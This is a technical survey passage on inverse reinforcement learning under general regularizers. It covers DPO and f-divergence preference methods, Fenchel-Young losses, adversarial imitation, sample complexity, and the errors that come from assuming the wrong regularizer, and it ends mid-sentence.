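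Boularias and colleagues compared relative entropy IRL with maximum entropy IRL, which used a transition model learned from samples. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states and ten demonstrations, both methods recovered nearly the right reward. On a 50 × 50 grid, the learned model was inaccurate and the policy from maximum entropy IRL earned an average reward of zero, while relative entropy IRL found a reward similar to the true one from ten demonstrations and ten sampled paths. On the ball-in-a-cup toy, relative entropy IRL reached a 100% success rate with 1,000 sampled paths, averaged over three runs. These results show the benefit of not needing a transition model, but they don't test whether a reference policy describes demonstrators better than entropy alone.

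### Preference optimization in language models

The reference policy is known exactly in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward to the comparisons, then train the model to maximize this reward minus β KL(π‖π_ref). Here π_ref is the model before this stage, and β plays the role of τ. The state is a prompt and the action is a complete response. The episode ends after the response, so the policy determines the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

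Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this inversion to avoid fitting a separate reward. It writes the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus the prompt term and puts it into the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response a to response b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

The prompt term cancels because the two responses in each comparison answer the same prompt. Fitting π to the comparisons then gives both a reward and its optimal policy.

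DPO therefore involves two choice models, one for the person comparing responses and one for the trained model. The first is the Bradley–Terry model, a softmax over two options with strength 1, which amounts to assuming that the person is Shannon-regularized with a uniform reference. The divergence from π_ref applies only to the trained model. If people tend to pick the longer response out of habit, DPO will treat that habit as reward, whichever divergence the developers choose.

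Wang and colleagues replace log(π/π_ref) in DPO with f′(π/π_ref). They first write the optimal policy with a normalizer that divides the whole expression, which is correct only for KL(π‖π_ref). Their theorem uses the correct form, which subtracts the normalizer from the reward. They require zero to lie outside the domain of f′, which amounts to steepness for the divergences they list. This requirement excludes chi-squared and total variation.

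In a test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons of chatbot responses, KL(π‖π_ref) gave the highest alignment accuracy, 67.2%, and the least varied responses. KL(π_ref‖π) gave the most varied responses but an accuracy of only 54.3%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two directions, reached 66.8% with slightly more variety than KL(π‖π_ref). The same β can regularize more strongly under one divergence than another, so these differences may not come from the shape of f alone.

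Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL(π‖π_ref) is too weak a penalty. If rewards range over R, the trained model can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as π_ref does, even when the response's estimated reward is wrong because the data hardly cover it. With a chi-squared penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R/β = 10, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

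Chi-squared alone can give a response zero probability, and the inversion then fails as it does for sparsemax. Huang and colleagues restore the inversion with the mixed divergence, which replaces log u in DPO with u + log u. They prove that the trained model is nearly as good as any policy that the comparison data cover well, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The same guarantee holds for any positive weight on the logarithm up to one. For DPO, they cite results in which the error depends on how well the data cover every candidate policy.

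*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to corrupted or private comparisons by replacing its logarithmic loss with a squared one. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies training that collects new comparisons as it goes, under any f that meets the condition of Wang and colleagues. It proves that the total shortfall from the optimal regularized objective grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The bound contains a factor that depends on f. This factor is 1 for KL(π‖π_ref), but for KL(π_ref‖π) it is the largest possible value of π/π_ref, so the guarantee can be much weaker.

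Other recent methods use an f-divergence in the training loss, where f determines how the loss separates good responses from bad ones. Because f is not a policy regularizer here, changing it does not by itself change the reward that a given policy implies. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) estimates a divergence between the distributions of aligned and unaligned responses, and extends this to training in which rewards, not a dataset of comparisons, define the two distributions. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes several earlier methods as estimating such a divergence and notes that, like DPO, they define the reward relative to π_ref.

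## How are rewards learned from a finite set of demonstrations?

An observer with a few hundred recorded trips does not know the commuter's policy exactly. Some junctions appear only once or twice, and a road may be missing because the commuter avoids it or just by chance. The softmax commuter takes the third road with probability 8%, but there is a 20% chance that they never take it in twenty mornings. A fitting method has to choose a reward from such data, often without knowing the transition law.

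### The fitting objective

The standard objective is the difference that defined the inverse problem earlier, with its sign reversed. It measures the demonstrator's regularized suboptimality under a candidate reward:

L(r) = max_π J(r,π) − J(r,π_E)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that, for any convex regularizer, minimizing L over a class of rewards gives exactly the rewards in that class that make the demonstrator optimal. If the class contains no such reward, minimizing L gives the reward under which the demonstrator is least suboptimal.

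The observer can estimate the demonstrator's expected reward by averaging over the recorded trips. The demonstrator's regularizer term does not depend on r, so the observer can leave it out. L is convex in r because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in r, minus another linear function.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s,a) = Σ θᵢ φᵢ(s,a). The best attainable value rises with θᵢ at a rate equal to the best policy's discounted count of feature i, for the same reason that the gradient of Ω* is the optimal policy. The gradient of L is therefore

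∂L/∂θᵢ = (learner's discounted count of feature i) − (demonstrator's discounted count of feature i)

where the learner follows the optimal policy for the current reward. This formula holds for every regularizer. The choice of Ω matters only through the learner's policy.

The commuter's roads take 10, 15 and 30 minutes, and each minute lowers the reward by w. Under the sparsemax policy (0.75, 0.25, 0), the commuter's trips average 1.25 minutes longer than the fastest trip. A sparsemax learner with w = 0.05 averages 1.875 minutes longer, so the gradient raises w until the two averages match at the true value, w = 0.1. A softmax learner would need w ≈ 0.244 to match the same average.

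A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature counts earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator under every weighting of these features. This includes the true weighting, even if the learned weights or the regularizer are wrong.

If the observer fits a separate value for each road, the result can depend on where the search starts. Starting from zero, one gradient step of size 1 gives the values (0.417, −0.083, −0.333), which sparsemax turns into exactly (0.75, 0.25, 0). The gradient is then zero, so the search stops. The third road's fitted value is 0.25 below the second's, which is the highest value that fits, while the true gap is 1.5. If the search had started with the third road at −5, that value would have stayed at −5. Under softmax, if the third road is missing from the record, its fitted value keeps falling unless a penalty on the reward stops it.

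### Why maximum likelihood fails for sparse policies

Maximum likelihood is the obvious alternative. It chooses the reward that maximizes the product of the model's probabilities for the observed actions. Under sparsemax, a single observed action with probability zero makes this product zero, however well the model fits the rest. Following the gradient doesn't fix this, because a small change to the value of a road well below the threshold leaves its probability at zero.

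Suppose that in 1,000 mornings the commuter takes the first road 750 times, the second 249 times and the third once, perhaps because of a wrong turn. With travel time as the only feature, sparsemax gives the third road a positive probability only if w is below 1/35, or about 0.029. The maximum likelihood estimate is 0.0285, less than a third of the true value. At that weight, the model predicts the second road on 43% of mornings, but the commuter took it on 25%. Minimizing the suboptimality instead gives w = 0.0988, so that one trip on the third road hardly affects the estimate.

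At a single junction with τ = 1, the suboptimality of a policy p under action values x is

ℓ(x,p) = Ω*(x) + Ω(p) − Σ p(a) x(a)

Blondel, Martins and Niculae call this a Fenchel-Young loss in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*. By the definition of Ω*, the loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when p is optimal for x. For a single observed action, p puts probability 1 on that action. If the values are (1, 0.5, −1), the loss for each observed road is as follows.

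| Road taken | Sparsemax, negative log-likelihood | Sparsemax, Fenchel-Young loss | Softmax, either loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.288 | 0.0625 | 0.555 |
| Second | 1.386 | 0.5625 | 1.055 |
| Third | infinite | 2.0625 | 2.555 |

The two losses are the same under Shannon entropy, so fitting a softmax model doesn't require choosing between them. For sparsemax, observing a choice of the third road gives a loss of Ω*(x) − x(3) = 1.0625 + 1 = 2.0625. The gradient is the learner's policy minus the observed action, or (0.75, 0.25, −1), so a descent step raises the third road's value and lowers the other two.

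The Fenchel-Young loss also punishes a model for how strongly it ruled an action out. For a differentiable regularizer, it equals

ℓ(x,p) = D(p‖p_x) + Σ p(a) κ(a)

where p_x is the optimal policy for x, D is the Bregman divergence, and κ(a) is again the gap between an unused action's value and its upper limit. For the third road, D is 0.8125 and κ is 1.25. An observer who minimized only the squared distance between probabilities would have the first term and not the second, and so would get no signal about the third road's value.

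### From single choices to whole trips

In a sequential problem, the demonstrator's suboptimality is the expected discounted sum of these single-junction losses:

L(r) = E_{π_E}[ Σₜ γᵗ ℓ(Q(sₜ,·), π_E(·|sₜ)) ]

This follows from writing the value at the start as a sum of the changes in value along the trip. It suggests two ways to estimate L from recorded trips. The path version subtracts the rewards collected on each trip from the value at its start. The choice version sums V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ,aₜ) over the junctions visited. Under Shannon entropy, V − Q is −τ log π, so the choice version is a discounted negative log-likelihood.

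The two versions agree on average but can differ in a sample, because the path version also counts the effects of chance. Suppose the bridge is normally closed on one morning in ten, but was closed on three of the ten recorded mornings. In the path version, seeing three detours when one was expected suggests that the commuter does not mind detours much. The choice version uses only the decision to drive towards the bridge.

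In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive this relationship for Shannon entropy over a fixed number of steps. If transitions are deterministic, the two versions are identical. If transitions are random, the path version is still convex in the reward, but the choice version, the likelihood, generally is not, so a search over rewards can get stuck at a local optimum. The same trade-off applies to other regularizers, because the choice version subtracts the expected value of the next state, which is convex in the reward.

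### Maximum causal Tsallis entropy imitation learning

Each gradient step on L requires solving a planning problem for the current reward. This is too slow in a large environment, so practical methods alternate between improving the reward and improving the policy.

Lee and colleagues start from the policy with the highest Tsallis entropy at q = 2 among those that match the demonstrator's feature counts. Adding the adversarial penalty on the reward turns the problem into a contest between a policy and a classifier D(s,a), which estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. The algorithm repeats three steps:

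1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs.
2. Train the classifier to tell these pairs from the demonstrator's.
3. Improve the policy, using −log D(s,a) as the reward plus a bonus for Tsallis entropy.

The last step of the printed algorithm has log D, which must be a mistake, because it would reward the learner for being easy to tell apart from the demonstrator. The text has the correct sign.

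When the learner's visits match the demonstrator's, the best classifier outputs ½ everywhere, so the reward is the constant log 2. As the imitation improves, the final classifier provides less information about what the demonstrator wanted. The method is therefore better suited to copying behaviour than to recovering a reward for later use.

For continuous actions, Lee and colleagues build the policy from several normal distributions and choose their weights by sparsemax, so the policy can drop components it doesn't need. A single normal distribution cannot represent a driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, since its most likely action would be to drive straight at it. The Tsallis entropy of such a mixture has a closed form:

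½ (1 − Σᵢⱼ wᵢ wⱼ N(mᵢ; mⱼ, Σᵢ + Σⱼ))

where wᵢ, mᵢ and Σᵢ are the weight, mean and covariance of component i, and N is the normal density. With two equally weighted components of standard deviation 1 in one dimension, the entropy is 0.359 if their means coincide and 0.428 if the means are 4 apart. Maximizing it pushes the components apart. Lee and colleagues call the entropy proportional to the distance between the means, but it levels off once the components barely overlap. The Shannon entropy of a mixture has no closed form, so a program has to estimate it from samples.

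In their first experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the learner 300 demonstrations in an environment with four goals and four obstacles around a central point. They compared their Tsallis method with a Shannon version that used softmax weights. Both reached similar average returns, but a learner can easily do that by always heading for the same goal. With the same number of components, the Tsallis version learned to reach all the goals, while components of the Shannon version collapsed onto one another.

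They also tested robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 4 to 25 demonstrations and three random seeds. The Tsallis version had the highest average return on HalfCheetah, Reacher and Ant as the number of demonstrations increased, and about the same return as the Shannon version on Walker2d. The compared methods differ in their entropy, their mixture weights and how the program computes the entropy, so we can't say how much of the gain comes from the regularizer. The experts were trained with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, so we can learn little from these results about whether demonstrators follow sparsemax.

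### Regularized adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Jeon and colleagues change the classifier so that it leaves behind a usable reward. Their method, RAIRL, generalizes an earlier Shannon method called AIRL. Let r_π be the closed-form reward under which the learner's current policy π is optimal. The classifier estimates the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator as

D(s,a) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_π(s,a) − r(s,a)))

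where r is the reward to be learned. The best possible classifier gives μ_E/(μ_E + μ_π), where μ_E and μ_π are the two occupancy measures. Solving for r gives

r(s,a) = r_π(s,a) + log( μ_E(s,a)/μ_π(s,a) )

Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the logarithm is zero and r is the demonstrator's closed-form reward. In each round, the algorithm collects trips, updates r through the classifier, and improves the policy on r minus the regularizer.

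Jeon and colleagues describe the policy update as a compromise between moving towards the demonstrator's policy and staying close to the previous one. Their equation omits a term, the KL divergence between the new and old occupancy measures, which counteracts the pull towards the previous policy. For Shannon entropy at a single junction, it cancels that pull entirely, and one exact round reaches the demonstrator's policy.

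With other regularizers, exact rounds can overshoot. Suppose the demonstrator's policy is (0.574, 0.348, 0.078) and the learner starts from the uniform policy with the q = 2 regularizer. The first round gives the three roads rewards with successive gaps of 0.5 and 1.5. The best response is (0.75, 0.25, 0), so the learner drops the third road. In the next round, every example of that road comes from the demonstrator, and the classifier raises the road's reward without limit. In practice, the method takes small steps with neural networks, which makes this overshooting less likely.

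Jeon and colleagues tried two forms for the reward r. One is an unrestricted neural network. The other, the density-based model, applies the derivative of the regularizer to learned action probabilities and adds a term that depends only on the state. They ran every experiment five times.

In a four-armed bandit, a single choice among four actions, the dense demonstrator used probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and the sparse one (0, 0, 1/3, 2/3). The experiment covered Shannon entropy, Tsallis entropy, and the exponential, cosine and sine regularizers. For the dense demonstrator, both the unrestricted network and the density-based model recovered the closed-form reward. For the sparse one, the unrestricted network failed on the two unused arms because it had no samples of them by the end of training. The density-based model succeeded because its probabilities must sum to one.

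Under a sparse regularizer, the closed-form reward of an unused arm is only an upper bound on its actual reward, so the density-based model succeeded by reproducing the formula's convention, without learning how bad the unused arms are.

In the second test, Bermuda World, an agent starts somewhere on a line and moves across a plane in one of eight directions. The demonstrator heads for one of three targets and strongly favours nearer ones, with weights inversely proportional to the fourth power of distance. It uses at most three of the eight directions at any position. With 1,000 demonstrations, both reward models trained policies with similar Bregman divergences from the demonstrator. When Jeon and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on the learned rewards, the density-based model did better than the other model, and regularizer strengths of 5 and 10 did better than 1. In every case,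 the lowest divergence was about the same as that of behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy the demonstrated actions.

The third test used four MuJoCo robots with 100 demonstrations each and Tsallis regularizers with q = 1, 1.5 and 2. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the learner reached the expert's score for every q, but how closely its policy matched the expert's varied. The divergence between them was usually smallest for q = 2 and largest for q = 1, even when measured by the divergence that q = 1 is meant to minimize. On Ant, the method did not reach the expert's score within two million steps, and the density-based model did much worse than the unrestricted network.

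Agents trained from scratch on the learned rewards performed far worse than the demonstrator in these continuous tasks, which is a serious failure for a method meant to recover rewards. Jeon and colleagues suspect that training is too noisy because probability densities have no upper limit.

Their settings suggest another explanation. The regularizer strength was 0.0001 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.000001 for Walker2d and Ant, and the closed-form reward is proportional to the strength. At 0.0001 under Shannon entropy, an action three standard deviations from the mean of a normal policy has a reward only 0.00045 below that of the mean. A classifier that outputs 51% when the correct output is 50% adds an error of 0.04 to the learned reward, about 90 times that difference. The learner could still imitate well because the classifier corrects it throughout training, but a new agent has only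 the final reward to learn from.

### Mirror-descent inverse reinforcement learning

Han, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address the noise by limiting how far the reward can move in each round. They keep a target policy and move it part of the way towards the latest estimate of the demonstrator's policy. Mirror descent takes this step in the gradient of the regularizer, not in the probabilities themselves:

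∇Ω(new target) = (1 − η) ∇Ω(old target) + η ∇Ω(estimate)

up to a constant shared by all actions in a state. The step size η is between 0 and 1. The reward for the next round is the closed-form reward of the new target, so the learner always has a goal not far from where it was before.

The regularizer determines the path from the old target policy to the estimated policy. Suppose the old target is uniform and η = ½. Under Shannon entropy, if the estimate is the softmax commuter's policy, the new target is (0.466, 0.363, 0.171), which is also the softmax policy for the same values at τ = 2. Under q = 2, if the estimate is the sparsemax policy (0.75, 0.25, 0), the new target is the average of the old target and the estimate, (0.542, 0.292, 0.167).

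Shrinking η over time averages out errors. With η = 1/t in round t and the q = 2 regularizer, the target is the unweighted average of all the estimates so far, so a single bad estimate has less influence as rounds accumulate. Han and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining Bregman divergence proportional to 1/T after T rounds, and report better imitation than earlier adversarial methods across their benchmarks.

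### Classification followed by regression

Adversarial training is unstable partly because the reward and the policy chase each other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates the two for Shannon entropy. Its method, GenPQR, works as follows at τ = 1:

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, û(s,a) = log π̂(a|s).
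2. Choose a reference distribution ρ(a|s) over actions and a function g(s) for the average reward under ρ. Use regression to estimate Q̂, the ordinary value of each action for an agent that earns û − g and follows ρ from the next state on.
3. Return r̂(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Σ_b ρ(b|s) Q̂(s,b) + g(s).

The second step usually takes several regressions. Each one predicts the immediate reward û − g plus the discounted value that the previous regression estimated for the next state. The regressions use recorded transitions, so the observer doesn't need a separate model of the environment.

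ρ and g together select one reward from the shaping family. Putting all of ρ on one action gives the anchor-action rule from economics, but other choices may be easier to justify. If a second data set records the average reward earned in each state, the observer can set ρ to the demonstrator's own policy and g to that average. For the softmax commuter's repeated mornings, the observer can recover (1, 0.5, −1) exactly from the average daily reward of 0.67, without knowing the reward of any particular road.

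Only the first step is specific to Shannon entropy. For another regularizer, the observer would replace log π̂ with the closed-form reward computed from π̂, including the terms shared by all actions in a state. Every action must have positive probability, because the reward of an unused action is uncertain, and if that action were the anchor, the error in its reward would affect every other reward.

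The change would also affect how classifier errors spread. Suppose an action's true probability is 0.001 and the classifier estimates 0.01. At τ = 1, this error changes the derivative of the regularizer by 2.3 under Shannon entropy, by 43 under Tsallis entropy with q = ½, and by 0.009 with q = 2. For this reason, the 2025 paper suggests keeping estimated probabilities away from zero. Its error bound for Shannon entropy grows as the smallest action probability shrinks.

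The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier anchor-action method by Geng and colleagues, in a simulated environment over 100 random seeds. Both methods start from the same estimated policy, but DeepPQR learns one of its quantities only from transitions that follow the anchor action, while GenPQR's regressions use all transitions. With 200 trajectories in which the anchor action was rare, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common anchor, the errors were 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. When the number of actions rose from 5 to 40, the anchor appeared about an eighth as often, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

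Another test with 20 actions added a separate sample of trajectories that recorded states and rewards but not actions. With 5,000 of these trajectories, the error fell from 0.443 to 0.210, but with only 100 there was no clear improvement.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

When the reward is linear in known features, a finite sample changes the path version of L only through the demonstrator's feature counts, whatever the regularizer. If the estimated counts are off by a vector Δ, the sample loss differs from the true loss by θ·Δ, apart from a constant. The fitted weights θ̂ minimize the sample loss, so their true loss exceeds the minimum by at most (θ̂ − θ*)·Δ, where θ* are the best weights. With n independent trips, Δ shrinks as 1/√n, and so does this bound if the weights have a fixed maximum size.

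The bound is pessimistic because θ̂ − θ* usually shrinks along with Δ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this in their 2026 paper to prove that, for Shannon entropy, both the excess loss and the squared error in the weights shrink at the faster rate of 1/n once n is large enough. The result holds even if the reward class does not contain the true reward and the demonstrator does not visit every state. When transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, a lower bound shows that no method can improve on the rate for the weights, apart from logarithmic factors. Standard large-sample theory then puts the expected KL divergence between the demonstrator's and the learner's path distributions at about d/(2n) for d features, or 0.0025 with five features and 1,000 trips.

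Behavioural cloning can achieve the same 1/n rate if the policy has a simple form with d parameters. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore saves data only when the reward is simpler to describe than the policy. This is plausible for a commuter, who may weigh time, tolls and stress the same way at many junctions.

The proof requires the curvature of L to change smoothly with the weights, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave other regularizers to future work. Under sparsemax, the curvature jumps. In the example where only travel time matters, the learner uses all three roads when w is below 0.029, and the second derivative of L with respect to w is about 217. It drops to 12.5 when the learner uses two roads, and to zero once w exceeds 0.2 and only the first road remains. In this last region, the data give only a lower limit on w, however many mornings the observer records.

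Away from these jumps, sparsemax does not necessarily require more data than softmax. At w = 0.1, if the observer assumes the right regularizer, the standard error of the estimate after 300 mornings is about 0.010 for a sparsemax commuter and 0.011 for a softmax one. The sparsemax commuter's choices change less with w, but they are also less noisy, and the two effects nearly cancel.

If the reward has no simple form, the number of demonstrations needed can be much larger. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) study the Shannon entropy case with one long recording, in which successive states depend on each other. They estimate the policy by penalized maximum likelihood, then choose the reward from the shaping family whose average square is smallest over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits.

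For N recorded steps, state dimension m and action values with smoothness β, the squared error of the learned reward shrinks roughly as N^(−2β/(2β+m)). The lower bound has the same dependence on N, apart from logarithmic factors. With β = 1, halving the squared error takes 4 times as much data in two dimensions and 64 times as much in ten. A recording that moves slowly between parts of the environment also needs to be longer.

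The level of the reward they estimate is set by convention. For the commuter's repeated mornings, the estimate converges to (0.33, −0.17, −1.67), which has the right differences between rewards but not the true level. Their bounds also require every candidate policy to give each action at least some fixed positive probability, which excludes sparsemax.

### Fits to real routes

All the Tsallis experiments above use simulated demonstrators. The closest fit of a sparse convex regularizer to human behaviour comes from transport research. *A Perturbed Utility Route Choice Model* (Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen, 2022) uses more than 1.3 million GPS traces of trips in Greater Copenhagen.

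In their model, a traveller spreads one unit of flow over the links of the road network. The traveller maximizes the utility of the links minus a convex cost of the flow on each one. The marginal cost is zero at zero flow, so the regularizer is not steep and the traveller can leave links unused. On every used link, the first-order condition is

utility of the link − marginal cost of its flow = value of the junction it leaves − value of the junction it enters

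The observed flow determines the marginal cost. The junction values are unknown, but the analyst can eliminate them by combining links and then estimate the weights on travel time and other features by linear regression. Estimation doesn't require solving a planning problem or listing the possible routes. Unused links give only inequalities, as unused actions do under sparsemax, so the regression leaves them out.

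This regularizer applies to the flow on each link, so it is a convex function of the occupancy measure, not a policy regularizer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 theory also covers such functions. Under a policy regularizer, the commuter's penalty at a junction depends only on how traffic splits there, but in the Copenhagen model it also depends on how much traffic arrives. The fit therefore supports sparse regularization of routes in general more than it supports sparsemax at each junction.

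The flows also combine trips by many drivers. If half of them always take the motorway and the other half never do, the pooled data look the same as if every driver chose at random for each trip. In that case the regularizer describes how tastes vary across the population rather than how often any one driver makes a mistake.

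## What goes wrong if the assumed regularizer is not the demonstrator's, and can data reveal it?

Every fitting method described so far starts from a regularizer that the analyst chose in advance. Let Ω be the demonstrator's regularizer and Ω̂ the analyst's, each multiplied by its strength, and suppose that the demonstrator uses every action. The true reward is the closed-form reward for Ω plus some shaping, and the inferred reward is the closed-form reward for Ω̂ plus some shaping. The formula of Jeon and colleagues is linear in the regularizer, so subtracting one reward from the other leaves the same formula applied to the difference G = Ω̂ − Ω:

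r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) = ∇G(a) − Σ_b π_E(b|s) ∇G(b) + G(π_E(·|s)) + φ(s) − γE[φ(s′)]

The first three terms are the difference between the two regularizers' gradients with respect to the occupancy measure, evaluated at the observed behaviour. In a single choice, only ∇G(a) affects the gaps between actions.

If the analyst assumes the right form of regularizer but the wrong strength, the inferred reward is a multiple of the true one plus shaping, so it still ranks all policies correctly. Assuming the wrong reference policy under a KL penalty adds a fixed term, τ log π0, to the reward. If the regularizer has the wrong shape, however, the error depends on the observed policy, so the same mistake about the same commuter produces different errors in different environments. Those differences make it possible to detect the mistake.

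### The commuter misread in both directions

As calculated earlier, an analyst who assumes sparsemax with τ = 1 infers gaps of 0.226 and 0.271 for the softmax commuter, whose true gaps are 0.5 and 1.5. With the first road set to 1, the inferred values are (1, 0.774, 0.504). Both gaps are too small, and the second has shrunk far more. Raising the assumed τ to 2.21 would correct the first gap but raise the second only to 0.60.

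In the other direction, the sparsemax commuter's policy is (0.75, 0.25, 0). An analyst who assumes Shannon entropy infers that the gap between the first two roads is log 3 (about 1.10) instead of 0.5, and that the third road's value is minus infinity.

With real data, the analyst would probably avoid the infinity by smoothing the counts, for example by adding half a trip to each road. The inferred gap between the second and third roads would then be 6.2 after 1,000 mornings and 8.5 after 10,000. The estimate keeps growing as the record gets longer and never converges, though the commuter's preferences have not changed.

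### A wrong decision

Much of this damage doesn't show in a single choice between roads. Under any regularizer that treats actions symmetrically, the road chosen most often is among the best, so both analysts still rank the first road first. The size of the reward gaps matters once an option mixes the outcomes.

Suppose the first road closes to private cars, but a bus still takes it on 65% of mornings and takes the third road on the rest. Under the commuter's true rewards, the bus is worth 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × (−1) = 0.30, less than the second road's 0.5. If the rewards are inferred by assuming sparsemax when the commuter actually follows softmax, the bus is worth 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.504 = 0.826 and the second road 0.774, so a machine that maximizes the inferred reward puts the commuter on the bus.

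Changing the assumed strength would not help, because it scales all the gaps by the same factor. The question is how often the bus must follow the first road to beat the second, and the true answer is 75% of mornings. The table gives each analyst's answer when all commuters have the values (1, 0.5, −1) and τ = 1.

| Commuter's regularizer | Analyst assumes Shannon | Analyst assumes q = 2 | Analyst assumes q = ½ |
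|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 75% | 54% | 83% |
| Tsallis q = 2 | 100% | 33% to 100% | 100% |
| Tsallis q = ½ | 70% | 58% | 75% |

For the two commuters who use every road, assuming too high an index makes the rarely used road look less harmful than it is, so the machine accepts too much risk. Assuming q = ½ for a Shannon commuter makes the machine too cautious. The sparsemax commuter's row shows a range even under the right regularizer, because the commuter's behaviour sets only an upper limit on the third road's value. With the half-trip rule, the Shannon analyst's answer is 85% after 1,000 mornings and 89% after 10,000, instead of 100%, so more data move it further from the truth.

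In sequential problems, assuming the wrong regularizer can also reverse the inferred ranking of routes. In the earlier example, the Shannon commuter has a road to work worth 1, but on 79% of mornings heads instead for a junction with ten roads worth 0 each, because Shannon entropy adds a bonus of 2.30 for having ten options. Under the q = 2 regularizer, that bonus is only 0.45. An analyst who assumes q = 2 therefore attributes the rest of the commuter's preference to reward, and infers that the roads beyond the junction are worth 0.12 more than the road to work, when they are actually worth 1 less.

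### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which wrong models of the demonstrator still lead to an acceptable reward. They assume unlimited data and consider three models: perfect optimality, maximum causal entropy, and Boltzmann rationality, a softmax over ordinary action values that ignore randomness in the demonstrator's future actions. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which they prove happens exactly when the two rewards differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling, and changes that leave each action's expected reward unchanged.

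By the stronger standard, both softmax models are robust only to a wrong strength, which may vary with the reward. Treating a demonstrator with q = ½ as a Shannon demonstrator therefore fails this standard for at least some rewards, as the 70% in the table illustrates.

Boltzmann rationality is robust to more mistakes under the weaker standard. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the right optimal policies exactly when the demonstrator gives every action positive probability and gives the best actions the highest probability. A demonstrator with any steep symmetric regularizer meets this condition in a single choice, but a maximum entropy demonstrator may fail it in a sequential problem, as the commuter who prefers the ten-road junction does. For an analyst who assumes maximum entropy, Skalse and Abate found no intuitive description of the mistakes that preserve the optimal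 policies, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does not give one either. The optimality model is not robust to any mistakes under either standard.

These theorems do not cover sparse policies, because the definition of robustness requires the assumed model to be able to produce the observed policy. Skalse and Abate suggest that this hardly matters in practice, since a sensible algorithm would treat a probability of zero as a small positive one. That is reasonable if only the best action matters. If the size of the gap matters too, the half-trip example shows that the result depends on how small a probability the algorithm picks. Even an analyst who correctly assumes sparsemax fails the stronger standard, because third-road values of −1 and −100 produce the same behaviour but rank policies differently.

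### How large the errors can be

Under those standards, two rewards that rank policies almost identically would count as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore replaces the standards with a distance between rewards. It removes shaping from each reward by taking the smallest equivalent one, scales the result to length one, and halves the distance between the two. The distance is 0 when the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in reverse order. For the softmax commuter's repeated mornings, the reward inferred by assuming sparsemax is only 0.11 from the true reward, so a reward can be fairly close to the true one and still favor the wrong option.

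Their main negative result is that no model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1 when the observed policy may be slightly off. This covers softmax, sparsemax and the other strictly convex regularizers discussed here. The difficulty comes from demonstrators who are almost indifferent. A softmax commuter with values (0.01, 0.005, −0.01) and another with the opposite values choose each road with probabilities that differ by less than 0.8 percentage points, so a tiny error in the observed policy can make one look like the other. A small error does much less harm when the commuter has clear preferences, so the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every reward but doesn't show that typical inferences fail.

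Two further theorems show that the distance can reach 0.5 if the analyst's discount factor is even slightly wrong, or if the transition law is even slightly wrong and rewards may depend on the state an action leads to. A reward that is pure shaping under the demonstrator's discount factor leaves the demonstrator indifferent between policies, but under a slightly different discount factor it ranks some policies above others. Since shaping leaves behaviour unchanged under every policy regularizer, no choice of Ω avoids this problem. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the class of rewards might avoid it, provided that the class contains the true reward.

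Another way to allow for a wrong model is to treat the demonstrator as slightly suboptimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) note that their transfer guarantees still hold in this case, with an added error term for the shortfall. Under the true reward, the sparsemax commuter falls 0.12 short of the optimum for the Shannon objective, and the softmax commuter falls 0.12 short of the optimum for the q = 2 objective. The constants in the bounds are so large that shortfalls of this size would leave no useful guarantee.

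### A more optimistic result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study maximum likelihood estimation with finite data. They measure model error by the KL divergence from the demonstrator's true policy to the assumed one, and reward error by the squared distance between parameters.

Hong and colleagues begin with a worst case. When actions are continuous, for any data set and any assumed model there is a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, yet the squared error of the estimated parameters is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the actions in the data, so they consider it unlikely in practice.

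Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature of at least c. Then

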